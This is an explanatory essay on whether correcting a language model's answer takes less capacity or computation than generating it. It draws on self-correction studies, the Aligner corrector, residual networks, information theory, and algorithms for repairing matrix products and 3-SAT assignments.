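# Is correcting an answer easier than generating it?

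## What the question asks

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It cannot take back a token it has written, so an early mistake stays in the answer and later tokens build on it. Many systems therefore add a second pass, in which a model reads the question and the finished answer, then writes a new answer. The usual argument for this is that improving an answer takes less ability than producing it. If so, a small, cheap model could correct the answers of a large, expensive one. Whether improving an answer is easier depends on what "easier" means and on the kind of mistake in the answer.

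In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a school arithmetic problem to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of that time. Christina needs 0.75 gift bags for each guest she invites, because a quarter of them will not come. She has invited 16 friends, and each bag costs 2 dollars. GPT-3.5 subtracted a quarter of the 16 guests, leaving 12, then multiplied by 0.75 to get 9 bags, or 18 dollars. It had allowed for the absent guests twice. The right answer is 12 bags, or 24 dollars.

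A model can reach the correct answer by deleting the step that removed the absent guests and redoing the sums that follow, or by discarding its first answer and starting again from the question. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to review its work, it reached 24 dollars but wrongly identified the error as the figure of 0.75 bags per invited guest, which comes straight from the question. Although the run looks like a revision, it may well have been a fresh solution.

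The generator is the model that writes the first answer, called the draft. The corrector reads the question and the draft and writes the final answer. It may be another model or, as with the gift bags, the generator itself. In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its own answer with no outside information about whether it is right. A verifier, which can be a model, a program or a person, only judges whether an answer is right. A model's capacity is what it can represent and compute. Researchers usually approximate it by the number of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

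Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, put the division of labour into a formula. Write x for the question, d for a draft and y for the final answer. Then

P(y | x) = Σ P_generator(d | x) × P_corrector(y | x, d), summed over all possible drafts d.

A corrector can ignore the draft and generate its own answer, so in principle correcting is never harder than generating. In practice, a wrong draft can make the task harder because a model that sees it may follow it.

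### Four meanings of "easier"

Correcting an answer might be easier than generating one in the sense that a model with fewer parameters can do it. It might also take less computation per answer, or fewer training examples to learn. Or it might require less knowledge, since the draft already contains facts the corrector would otherwise have to supply.

A model can improve the answers of a much larger one. In *Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs*, Vernikos, Bražinskas and colleagues (2023) trained a small model to correct the grammar of sentences using drafts from Google's PaLM. The corrector had 250 million parameters, about one 250th of PaLM's 62 billion. On the standard measure, PaLM alone scored 59.9, the small model trained without drafts scored 59.4, and the corrector working from PaLM's drafts scored 62.5. The drafts also helped the small model learn from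 less data. With only 1,000 training examples, they raised its score by 15 points, although it still scored below PaLM alone with or without them.

The corrector used little computation, but producing a corrected answer took more than producing an uncorrected one. PaLM wrote five candidate answers for each sentence before the corrector began. One candidate worked just as well for grammar, but each corrected answer still required a full run of the large model plus a run of the small one. For this reason, Huang and colleagues asked for comparisons that use equal computation. One round of their own procedure took three calls to the model, while a plain answer took one.

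Correcting grammar is a poor test of knowledge, because the sentence already supplies the content. Correcting a wrong year of birth in a short biography is a better test. The correction is four digits long and takes almost no computation to write, but a corrector can't produce it without knowing the year or being able to look it up.

A draft can also make the final answer worse. Vernikos and colleagues trained a small model to correct drafts of one-sentence news summaries. Although it saw the articles as well as the drafts, it did slightly worse than the same model trained on the articles alone. They attribute this to the poor quality of the drafts.

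### Finding, fixing and leaving alone

Correction consists of several tasks, and Li (2026) defines three of them separately in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*. In detection, the model is given a question and a solution and must decide whether the solution is right. In localisation, it is given a wrong solution and must identify the step where the first error occurs. In repair, it must write a solution that ends in the right answer, with or without being told which step was wrong. Real systems divide the work differently. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), the prompt numbers the steps of a solution and the model must return the number of the first wrong step, or zero if there is none, which combines detection with localisation. In *FactCorrector* (2026), a critic model comments on the draft and a refining model uses the comments to rewrite it.

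Detecting a wrong answer can take about as much work as producing an answer. In the *S²R* (2025) experiments, models told to check an answer without solving the problem again tended to solve it again anyway. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on a standard set of competition mathematics problems, solving again gave the right verdict on 80% of answers, compared with 66% for checking the answer directly. However, solving again caught only 67% of the wrong answers, compared with 78% for direct checking.

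A model can also correct an answer without first detecting that it is wrong. Li asked Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, to judge 148 of its own wrong solutions, and it marked only 15 as wrong. When asked to verify and correct the same solutions, it got 43 right. Presumably it solved many of the problems again and happened to do better.

A corrector must also leave correct drafts unchanged, which a generator never has to do. For example, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats 2 yogurts a day and 4 yogurts cost 5 dollars. It correctly answered 75 dollars. When they then told it to find problems with its answer, it counted only 15 days' worth of spending and changed the answer to 37.50 dollars. Huang and colleagues say that preventing such changes is the key to successful self-correction.

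### The break-even rule

How much this duty matters follows from simple arithmetic. Let p be the share of drafts that are right. The fix rate r is the share of wrong drafts that the corrector makes right, and the break rate b is the share of right drafts that it makes wrong. Right answers after correction are either right drafts that survived, p(1 − b) of the total, or wrong drafts that the corrector fixed, (1 − p)r. Hence

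accuracy afterwards = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)r.

Subtracting p leaves a change of (1 − p)r − pb, so correction helps only if r exceeds bp/(1 − p). Reitich (2026) stresses in *Correction and Corruption* that this holds exactly for any set of questions marked before and after correction, and depends on no theory of how models behave.

Suppose there are 1,000 questions and p = 0.60, so 600 drafts are right and 400 are wrong. For correction to raise accuracy, the fix rate must exceed 1.5 times the break rate. A corrector that breaks 5% of the right drafts loses 30 answers, so it has to fix more than 30 of the 400 wrong ones, or 7.5%. Now let p = 0.95, so 950 drafts are right and 50 are wrong. The fix rate must then exceed 19 times the break rate. A corrector that breaks 5% of the right drafts now loses 47 or 48 answers and would have to fix nearly all of the wrong ones to make up for it. If the break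 rate is above 1/19, or about 5.3%, correction lowers accuracy even if it fixes every wrong draft.

For a strong generator, then, a corrector must first of all leave right answers alone. GPT-4's results in 2023 fit this. Huang and colleagues gave it 200 school mathematics problems, and it got 191 right in its first drafts but only 183 right after one round of self-review. Since only nine drafts were wrong, Reitich calculates that GPT-4 must have broken between 8 and 17 right answers. When the experimenters used the known solutions to keep it from changing right drafts, the score rose from 191 to 195, which means it fixed four of the nine wrong ones.

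Newer models do better, though their gains are small where checking is hard. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Pro revise its answers to difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions. Accuracy rose from 84.0% to 85.1%, which was not statistically significant. Their counts imply that the model fixed a quarter of its wrong drafts and broke about 3.5% of its right ones, when it needed to fix about 18% to break even. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, started from 35% on questions of the same kind. Breaking even is easier from a low start because there are more wrong drafts to fix and fewer right ones to break, but Haiku broke 38% of its right drafts and ended half a point down. Gemini 3 Pro did better on puzzles where the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which a model can check by substituting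 its answer. Its accuracy rose from 97% to 100%, and it broke no right drafts.

A corrector can break a much larger share of right answers and still raise accuracy if the generator is weak, because few of the drafts are right to begin with. Welleck and colleagues trained a small corrector for a generator that solved only 8.6% of a set of school mathematics problems, and it raised the figure to 21.3%. They also reported the score when the corrector was applied only to wrong drafts. The two scores imply that it fixed about 17% of wrong drafts and broke about 35% of right ones. If 60% of the drafts had been right, those rates would have lowered accuracy to 46%.

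Equivalently, correction helps only while p is below r/(r + b). Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, prove that if the two rates stay constant, accuracy under repeated correction converges to this ratio, whatever the accuracy of the first drafts. Repeated correction therefore lowers accuracy that starts above the ratio, just as it raises accuracy that starts below it. For Gemini 3 Pro on the reasoning questions, the ratio would be about 88%. In the paper's tests on eight models over five rounds, accuracy followed the predicted curve closely. The theory builds on *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), which separated the ability to keep right answers from the ability to correct wrong ones.

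A model's rates can vary, however, so rates measured on one pairing or one kind of problem are a weak guide to another. Reitich had two open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, solve 500 arithmetic problems alone and then again with the other's worked solution in view. Llama's accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Mistral's rose from 35% to 85%, about what Llama had scored alone, so Mistral probably copied a good deal.

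The rule also concerns single drafts. Some systems revise several drafts of each answer and choose the most common result. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) notes that a net loss per draft need not lower the final score of such a system. Suppose a system has five drafts for each of two questions. On the first question, all five drafts are right, and revision makes two of them wrong, but the vote still comes out right. On the second, revision raises the number of right drafts from two to three, which changes the vote from wrong to right, so the system ends up with one fewer right draft overall but one more right answer.

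### The argument under test

The case for small correctors runs as follows.

1. A capable generator's draft is mostly right, so the residual, the difference between the draft and the wanted answer, is small.
2. A corrector can copy the right parts of a draft even if it could not have produced them.
3. A corrector can tell which parts to copy and which to change.
4. Supplying a small residual is a simpler task than producing the whole answer.
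5. A simpler task needs less capacity.
6. Therefore a model much smaller than the generator can correct the generator's drafts.

*Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument for a small corrector of the same name. The conclusion is about parameters, not total computation, and it extends to training data and knowledge only if further premises cover them.

Some errors fit the argument that correcting an answer is easier than generating it. In one problem from Welleck and colleagues, a dog owner spends 20 minutes a day grooming each of two dogs, and the task is to find the total hours spent in 30 days. The generator's short program printed the total in minutes. The corrector copied the program and added a line dividing by 60.

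Premise 3 assumes a lot, since it covers detection, localisation and restraint. It depends on the generation–verification gap, which is how much better a model is at judging answers than at producing them. Premise 4 can be doubted for a different reason, because a residual of only a few words can still take a lot of work to fix. A wrong answer to a hard yes-or-no question differs from the right one by a single word, but finding out which word is right takes as much effort as answering the question in the first place.

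The argument has two counterexamples. One is deep reasoning errors, where the draft misreads the problem or picks a method that cannot work. The corrector can reuse little of the draft after that point and has to solve the problem itself. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer errors but more of this kind, which would leave a small corrector with the cases it is least able to handle. The evidence is weak so far, because the study had only 30 wrong solutions from its strongest model and the models classified their own errors.

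The other is the missing fact, as with the year of birth. Here the residual is tiny and the corrector can copy nearly all of the draft, but it can't learn the year from the draft, however carefully it reads. It must have the fact in its parameters or get it from outside, and a model with fewer parameters can store fewer facts.

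## The argument from residual learning

The idea that a small residual takes little capacity to supply draws heavily on an analogy with image recognition. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained networks to name what is in a photograph. Such a network is a stack of layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers (a vector) into another. Deeper networks had generally done better, but past a certain depth, adding layers made them worse. On a standard set of small images, a 56-layer network made more errors than a 20-layer one.

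The 56-layer network made more errors than the 20-layer one on its training images as well as on new ones, so the cause was not memorisation of the training images, which often makes larger networks fail on new ones. A 56-layer network at least as good as the 20-layer one must exist, because one can be built by adding 36 layers that pass their input on unchanged to the trained 20-layer network. Training did not find that network or anything as good, and He and colleagues suspected that ordinary layers have difficulty learning to copy their input.

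Their remedy was to build the copying in. Let x be the input to a few layers and H(x) the output those layers ought to produce. Instead of training the layers to compute H(x), they trained them to compute the difference, F(x) = H(x) − x, and added the input back through a shortcut:

y = x + F(x).

If the best thing for the layers to do is copy, training only has to push F towards zero. If the best thing is close to copying, they only have to learn a small change. He and colleagues doubted that exact copying is ever best in practice, and claimed only that it is a better place to start from than nothing. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the networks had these error rates:

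| | Plain | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 layers | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The shortcut has no parameters, so the two networks in each row are the same size. The 3.5-point gain at 34 layers therefore comes from finding better parameter values in training, not from extra capacity. "Easier" here means that the network is easier to train, which doesn't imply that it could work with fewer parameters.

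A network that trains well does get more out of each parameter. On the small images, a 32-layer residual network with 0.46 million parameters had an error rate of 7.51%, against 8.39% for FitNet, an earlier design with 2.5 million. But the small residual did not make the layers that compute it smaller. He and colleagues measured the output of F and found it generally weaker than that of plain layers, and weaker still in deeper networks. Yet they gave F two or three full layers each time, and saw no advantage when it had only one.

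### From images to answers

Ji and colleagues carried the idea over to text in Aligner. They collected drafts from open models such as Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama 2, and had GPT-4, a large Llama 2 model and human annotators revise them. This gave about 50,000 triples of a question x, a draft d and a corrected answer y. Their corrector assigns a probability μ(y | d, x) to each possible final answer. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

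L = −(average of log μ(y | d, x) over the triples).

The loss is low when the corrector gives a high probability to the recorded correction. To justify this loss, Ji and colleagues relate it to the loss of the generator and corrector working together. Here π(d | x) is the generator's probability of writing draft d, and π′(y | x) is the pair's probability of producing y, given by Welleck and colleagues' sum over all possible drafts. The argument has three steps.

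1. No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term. Keeping only the draft in the training set gives π′(y | x) ≥ μ(y | d, x) π(d | x).
2. Taking logarithms and changing the sign turns the inequality round: −log π′(y | x) ≤ −log μ(y | d, x) − log π(d | x).
3. Averaged over the triples, the left side is the loss of the combined system. The right side is L plus a term that depends only on the generator. Training the corrector can't change that term, so making L smaller lowers an upper bound on the combined loss.

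Suppose the generator writes the training draft with probability 0.5 and two other drafts with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, and the corrector turns them into the wanted answer with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. Together they produce it with probability 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.57, so the loss is 0.56 in natural logarithms. The bound includes only the 0.40 from the training draft, so it equals 0.92.

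The derivation is correct, but it doesn't support the claim Ji and colleagues make straight after it, that improving an existing answer "significantly reduces the requirements on our model capacity". The inequality holds for a corrector of any size, including one that never looks at the draft. A result about capacity would have to show that small models can reach a low loss by correcting answers to questions where models of the same size can't do so by answering directly. Ji and colleagues don't prove this. Their evidence that a small corrector is enough comes from experiments, in which a small corrector improved the helpfulness and harmlessness of most of the larger models they tried.

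Even as a guarantee about the combined system, the bound is loose. Any particular wording of a long answer is improbable, so −log π(d | x) is large. For a draft of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, it is about 69. Cutting L from 5 to 2 would then lower the bound from 74 to 71, and the combined loss could be anywhere below 71. Ji and colleagues also applied the finished corrector to GPT-4 and Claude 2, which had not written any of the training drafts and might have been very unlikely to produce them.

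Ji and colleagues also borrowed from residual networks in their training procedure. They first trained the corrector on triples in which the "correction" was identical to the draft, so that it learned to copy. This warm-up improved the final corrector on two tests of helpfulness and harmlessness, and worked best with 10,000 to 50,000 examples. It fits He and colleagues' diagnosis that copying is hard to learn. (Ji and colleagues describe shortcuts as a cure for vanishing gradients, where the training signal fades on its way back through many layers. He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were unlikely to explain why their plain networks trained poorly, because they had checked that the signal was healthy.) But a residual network's shortcuts copy their input automatically, whereas Aligner has to learn to copy from examples and may do it imperfectly.

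The residuals in Aligner's data were also small partly by design. The models that revised drafts were instructed to change as little as possible and use no outside information. A corrector trained on such revisions learns from few examples that supply a missing fact or a new derivation. In use, however, Aligner sometimes made large changes. It more than tripled the average length of Claude 2's answers, so at least 70% of the final text was new.

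### Less uncertainty, same work

There is a version of the argument that does not depend on networks at all. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. If X is the question, D the draft and Y the wanted answer, then

H(Y | X, D) ≤ H(Y | X).

On average, someone who has seen the question and a draft is no less certain of the answer than someone who has seen only the question. This does not imply that less computation remains, because uncertainty about the answer and the computation needed to find it are different quantities.

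A draft can remove most of the uncertainty about an answer while saving little of the work of finding it. Suppose a reader wants to know how many of the 3,000 letters on a page are e. If the reader treats every total from 0 to 3,000 as equally likely, the uncertainty is about 11.6 bits. A draft then gives the total as 212, and the reader knows that its generator is always wrong by exactly one. The total must be 211 or 213, which leaves one bit of uncertainty, less than a tenth of the original. But the reader may still have to check every letter except one to settle it, because two unread letters could make the difference between 211 and 213.

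A draft that gave a separate count for each line could save a lot of work, because a reader who knew which line was wrong would only need to recount that line.

Strictly speaking, the entropy in this example is zero from the start, because the page fixes the answer. Entropy comes from Shannon's theory of information, which assumes an observer with unlimited computation. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points this out and gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play in board games using only the rules and games against itself. The rules are short and already determine the best moves, so by Shannon's measure the program learned next to nothing. An observer with unlimited computation who also knew exactly how answers depend on questions would not need a draft, because a generator produces its draft from the question and chance, and the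 observer could get everything relevant from the question.

A draft is useful only to an observer with limited computation, so the theory has to include those limits. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) does this by fixing a family of models and defining uncertainty as the lowest average loss that any model in the family can reach. Its example is an encrypted message, which contains as much Shannon information as the plain text but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. Decryption therefore creates usable information. A good draft can do the same for a small model, because the large model has already done the hard computation and the small one can use the result.

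This is a much better argument for small correctors than the one from entropy, but it doesn't settle the matter. Xu and colleagues prove that extra input never raises a family's uncertainty, provided the family includes models that ignore the input, and that a smaller family never has less uncertainty than a larger one that contains it. *Conditional probing* (2021) extends the definition to several inputs, which allows for a draft added to a question. With "small" and "large" for the two families, this gives

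H_small(Y | X, D) ≤ H_small(Y | X) and H_large(Y | X) ≤ H_small(Y | X).

For a small corrector to do better than a large generator, H_small(Y | X, D) would have to be lower than H_large(Y | X). The theory implies that both are lower than H_small(Y | X), but not which of the two is lower. That depends on how much the draft reduces the small model's uncertainty about the answer.

The results also concern the best model in each family, which training may not find, so they are compatible with Vernikos and colleagues' finding that a small model summarized news slightly worse with drafts than without them. In the same way, the 56-layer network trained by Kaiming He and colleagues did worse than a solution that provably existed.

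A corrector can also have a low average loss without doing the hard part, which is finding and fixing the error. If a 200-token solution has one wrong digit, a corrector that copies the solution unchanged still gets 199 tokens right.

### Adding a change and rewriting a text

Each block of a residual network adds a vector F(x) to its input x. If F(x) is small, the input passes through almost unchanged. The size of a text edit is not a comparable measure, since changing 211 to 213 alters one character but may depend on a full page of working. A text corrector must also rewrite everything it keeps, one token at a time, and can introduce new errors as it does so.

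An editor can avoid most of that rewriting. *Copy-as-Decode* (Liu, 2026) describes a format in which the model either names a range of lines to copy or writes new text. A program then inserts the copied lines, which the model can process in one pass because their tokens are already known. In three sets of edits, 74% to 98% of the tokens in the correct result were in lines that could be copied whole. Copying a passage of 8 to 512 tokens this way was 6.8 to 303 times faster than writing it out.

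This format comes close to a true shortcut for text. It saves computation on the text that stays, but the model must still decide what to change. When Liu randomly shifted the line numbers in perfect editing programs by at most one, the share of exactly correct results fell from 100% to about 15%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on a few hundred examples, chose the right lines and wrote the right new text for only 12–17% of the Python bug fixes held back for testing. Because the training set was so small, this result doesn't establish a limit for small models.

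Models can seriously damage text that they should leave unchanged. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, asked 19 models to make an edit and then reverse it, ten times, so that a perfect model would end with the original document. After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, the leading models of early 2026, had lost an average of 25% of the content. The edits were large reorganisations, such as splitting an account ledger by type of expense, so small corrections would presumably do less harm.

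Writing out whole files may not be the main cause of the damage. Four of the models did about 6 points worse when Laban and colleagues gave them tools to read and write files and run code. However, the models still tended to write files rather than make changes with code, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two methods.

Another difference is that the layers of a residual network are trained together, so the early layers can learn to produce vectors that help the later ones. A separate corrector receives only the finished text, so it can't use the generator's internal state, such as the other answers the generator nearly gave.

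Language models are residual networks, and their later layers behave somewhat like correctors. Csordás, Manning and Potts studied the open model Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten school mathematics problems, in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025). Layers in the second half changed the running vector much less than those in the first half. They mainly refined the prediction of the current token. Skipping them had little effect on later tokens, but they mattered as much to the current prediction as the early layers did.

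This is perhaps the best evidence for the analogy, but it is weak evidence that a corrector can be small, because refining takes up half of the model's layers. Refining may not need that many, since Csordás and colleagues conclude that models use their depth inefficiently. They cite earlier work in which removing half of a model's layers barely lowered its score on a test of general knowledge, but lowered its score on mathematics more.

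### How cheap is copying?

Defenders of small correctors can reply that copying the good parts of a draft takes time but very little capacity. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves this for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, by constructing one with only two layers that copies long strings. At each step, the transformer takes the last n tokens it has written, finds the same n tokens in the input, and writes the token that follows them there.

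The method can fail only if some sequence of n tokens occurs twice in the input. For random strings of length L over a vocabulary of D tokens, the chance of a repeat is below L²/Dⁿ. With 1,000 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and n = 3, it is less than one in a hundred million. The network's required width grows only with the logarithm of the string's length. Real text is far more repetitive than random strings, and the transformers that Jelassi and colleagues trained to copy also failed on strings with long repeated passages. A corrector also has to find its place again after each change, because the words it has just written may not appear in the draft. Still, the result makes it plausible that a small model can copy an answer it could not have generated.

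Ji and colleagues looked inside Aligner to see how it determines what to change. They compared the corrector's internal state when it continued the original answer with its state when it continued the correction, and extracted a direction that separates copying from correcting. The amount of editing varied almost linearly with how much of this direction they added (R² of about 0.93). They then followed the direction through the layers while the corrector wrote its first 20 tokens, in one case where it mostly copied and one where it made larger changes. The two cases differed mainly in the early layers. Ji and colleagues infer that the early layers determine how much to change and the remaining layers make the changes, and that this process is simpler than going from a question straight to a good answer.

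The steering result is fairly convincing evidence that the corrector represents how much to change. The claim about early layers rests on two examples. Neither result shows that the corrector represents which words are wrong or what should replace them, and neither measures the capacity needed to carry out a correction once the early layers have selected one.

Some of the same researchers later repeated the test on mathematics. In *Stream Aligner*, Lou, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained a corrector that works on one sentence at a time and returns each corrected sentence to the generator, which continues from there. More layers took part in deciding on corrections than in the original Aligner. They attribute this to the nature of mathematics, where they think finding the error is most of the work. They also say that on tasks that test ability, methods like Aligner depend heavily on the corrector's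 own ability.

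## What can be proved about repairing a near-solution

For some problems, computer scientists can count the steps needed to repair an almost correct answer and compare them with the steps needed to work one out from scratch. Repair takes far fewer steps for some of these problems, while for others a near-solution is no help at all. The counts measure computation rather than parameters, but they make it fairly clear what properties a problem needs for a draft to save work.

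### Matrix products

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two matrices A and B, each with n rows and n columns, produces a third of the same size. The textbook method computes each of the n² entries as a sum of n products, so it takes about n³ steps. Suppose we already have a draft C of the product in which a few entries are wrong.

In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check such a draft without redoing the multiplication. His method multiplies B by a random column x of n zeros and ones, then multiplies A by the result. It also multiplies C by x. If C is right, the two final columns are equal. Each of these multiplications takes only about n² steps, so the whole check does too.

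If a row of C contains an error, the two columns differ in that row at least half the time. This is because each wrong entry in the row is multiplied by a number in x, and switching that number between 0 and 1 changes the gap between the two columns in that row, so the gap can be zero for at most one of the two values. Twenty independent checks therefore all miss a wrong row less than once in a million times.

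Gąsieniec, Levcopoulos and colleagues (2016), in *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products*, turned this check into a method of repair. The simplest case is a draft with exactly one wrong entry. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the draft has 51 in place of 50. With x = (1, 1), A and B give the column (41, 93), while the draft gives (41, 94). The error must be in the second row, and recomputing one row takes only n² steps. (Two errors in the same row, one too high by 1 and the other too low by 1, would cancel out, and this choice of x would miss them.)

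Except when k is small, their fastest method for correcting up to k errors computes the residual directly. It randomly assigns every position in the grid to one of about 3k groups. For each group, it then sums the differences between the true product and the draft, which it can do without computing the product. At least two thirds of the time, a wrong entry has no other wrong entry in its group, so the sum is exactly the amount to add to it. The method repeats this with fresh groupings and takes the most common value for each position. It takes n² + kn steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. If k is unknown, the method can start with a small value, run Freivalds' check on the result, and try a larger value if the check fails.

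In autumn 2026 OpenAI published two AI-written proofs that together establish how fast the number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices from scratch grows with n. The October proof showed that the exponent of n can be brought as close as one likes to 2.25 (Kasanmascheff, *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*). *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) has since proved this by a different route, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives an explicit algorithm. The November proof established that no method can achieve a lower exponent. According to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), any circuit needs at least half of n^2.25 multiplications or divisions, because a lower exponent would violate a proven limit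 on how few operations are needed to check a list for repeated items.

Lower bounds like this are rare. Most comparisons between repairing and starting again hold only until someone finds a faster way of starting again, but this exponent cannot be lowered. Repair is faster while kn is below n^2.25, or k is below about n^1.25. The following figures are for grids with 10,000 rows and columns, or 100 million entries.

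| Task | Steps, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| Check the draft | 100 million |
| Repair 1,000 wrong entries | 110 million |
| Repair 90,000 wrong entries | 1 billion |
| Compute afresh, best exponent | 1 billion |
| Compute afresh, textbook method | 1 trillion |

The break-even point is 90,000 errors, or 0.09% of the entries. When Gąsieniec and colleagues wrote, the lowest known exponent was about 2.373, and the break-even point for grids of this size was about 300,000 errors. Better methods of generating have therefore narrowed the range in which correcting takes less computation. In practice the break-even point is probably much higher than 90,000, because the new exponent is primarily a theoretical result, as NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* notes. Repair would be faster than the textbook method for almost any number of errors.

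These methods rely heavily on random choices. *Correcting matrix products over the ring of integers* (2023) gives a method for whole numbers that doesn't, and it takes about √k × n² + k²n steps to correct k errors in an n × n product. For matrices of the same size as before, that is fewer steps than recomputing the product only up to about 85 errors.

Gąsieniec and colleagues point out that if every entry of a matrix product may be wrong, correcting the product includes computing it from scratch. They also note that when a product is mostly zeros, an all-zero matrix is already a good draft, so correcting that matrix is a way of multiplying. A draft is therefore useful only to the extent that it is better than one that takes no effort to produce.

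Fast checking also depends on the arithmetic. A variant of matrix multiplication that is useful for finding shortest routes replaces multiplication with addition, and addition with taking the smallest number. Freivalds' check doesn't work for this variant. Gąsieniec and colleagues cite a proof that one can check such a product much faster than n³ only if one can also find the shortest routes between all pairs of places much faster than n³.

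### Programs that correct themselves

An algorithm that repairs a matrix product works from one finished draft. *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems* (Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, 1993) studies a corrector that can also run the generator again. The generator is a program P that should compute a function f but is wrong on a small share of inputs. Running P again on the same input doesn't help if it returns the same wrong answer each time.

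Suppose f is linear, which means that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all inputs. The corrector can then pick a random input r and compute

P(x + r) − P(r).

If both answers are right, the difference is f(x). For example, let the inputs be the whole numbers from 0 to 100, with arithmetic that wraps round at 101, and let f multiply its input by 7. Then f(20) is 140 − 101 = 39, but suppose P always gives 30 for that input. With r = 50, the corrector runs P on 70 and 50 and gets 86 and 47. The difference is 39, which is the correct value of f(20), found without running P on 20.

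Since r is random, x + r is random too. If P is wrong on 5% of inputs, each of the two calls is wrong 5% of the time, so the difference is wrong at most 10% of the time, whatever x is. The corrector repeats this with new values of r and takes a majority vote. With 11 votes, it is wrong at most about 0.03% of the time. The guarantee requires P to be right on more than three quarters of its inputs, because otherwise each vote could be wrong half the time.

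This is a proven case of a weak corrector repairing the answers of a more capable generator. The corrector adds, subtracts and counts votes, and doesn't need to be able to compute f. Correcting this way does not save computation, because 11 votes take 22 calls to the program.

It also has two advantages that a model correcting text usually lacks: it can query the generator on other inputs, and it has an exact rule that connects the answers. With this rule, it can replace any input, even one that P always gets wrong, with two typical ones. This doesn't work for a year of birth, which isn't the difference between the answers to two randomly chosen questions.

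### A cost that doubles with every error

The work needed to repair a matrix product grows slowly with the number of errors. For other problems, such as 3-SAT, it grows very quickly. In 3-SAT, the task is to set n variables to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. A clause gives values for three variables, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true", and is satisfied if at least one variable has the value the clause gives it.

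3-SAT is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for a large family of other problems, including many in scheduling and routing. "Fast" here means polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

*A Probabilistic Algorithm for k-SAT and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Schöning, 1999) analyses a simple way of repairing a draft. The algorithm picks a clause that fails and flips the value of one of its three variables, chosen at random. It repeats this up to 3n times, and if some clause still fails, it goes back to the original draft and tries again.

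When a clause fails, all three of its variables have the unwanted value, so any solution must differ from the draft on at least one of them. Flipping one of the three at random therefore moves the draft towards the solution with probability at least 1/3 and away from it with probability at most 2/3. A walk with those odds reaches a goal d steps away with probability about (1/2)^d, so the method needs about 2^d tries to repair a draft with d wrong variables.

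With 100 variables, repairing a draft takes about 1,000 tries if 10 variables are wrong and about a million if 20 are wrong. *PPSZ is better than you think* (Scheder, 2021) gives a bound of roughly 1.307^n for solving 3-SAT from scratch, which is about 4 × 10¹¹ for 100 variables. The repair bound of 2^d, where d is the number of wrong variables, reaches that value at d = 38.6, so repair has the better guarantee for up to 38 wrong variables. (Both bounds omit polynomial factors.) A random assignment gets about 50 variables wrong, so even quite a bad draft can be useful.

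Repairing a draft that is no better than random takes more tries than starting without one. If 50 of the 100 variables are wrong, repair takes about 2^50, or 10¹⁵, tries. Schöning's full method draws a new random assignment for every try and needs only about (4/3)^100, or 3 × 10¹², because a few of the random assignments are much closer to a solution.

The corrector can check which clauses fail, but this may be a poor guide to which variables are wrong, and the distance d counts wrong variables. Burjons, Frei and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Optimal Solutions With Neighborly Help*, consider formulas that come with one draft for each clause, where the draft satisfies every clause except possibly that one. Even given all these drafts, finding an assignment that satisfies the whole formula is NP-hard. Their proof turns any 3-SAT formula into an equivalent one whose drafts a fast program can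 write by itself. Giving the program these drafts therefore doesn't help it, so they contain no usable information for it in Xu and colleagues' sense.

### Perfect answers to nearly the same question

A draft can also be a perfect answer to a slightly different question, for instance because the generator misread one condition. Computer scientists study this case as reoptimization. In *Reoptimization of Parameterized Problems*, Böckenhauer, Burjons and colleagues (2018) give the example of a railway that has put great effort into finding an optimal timetable, and then building work closes a station. The planners would like to adapt the old timetable instead of computing a new one.

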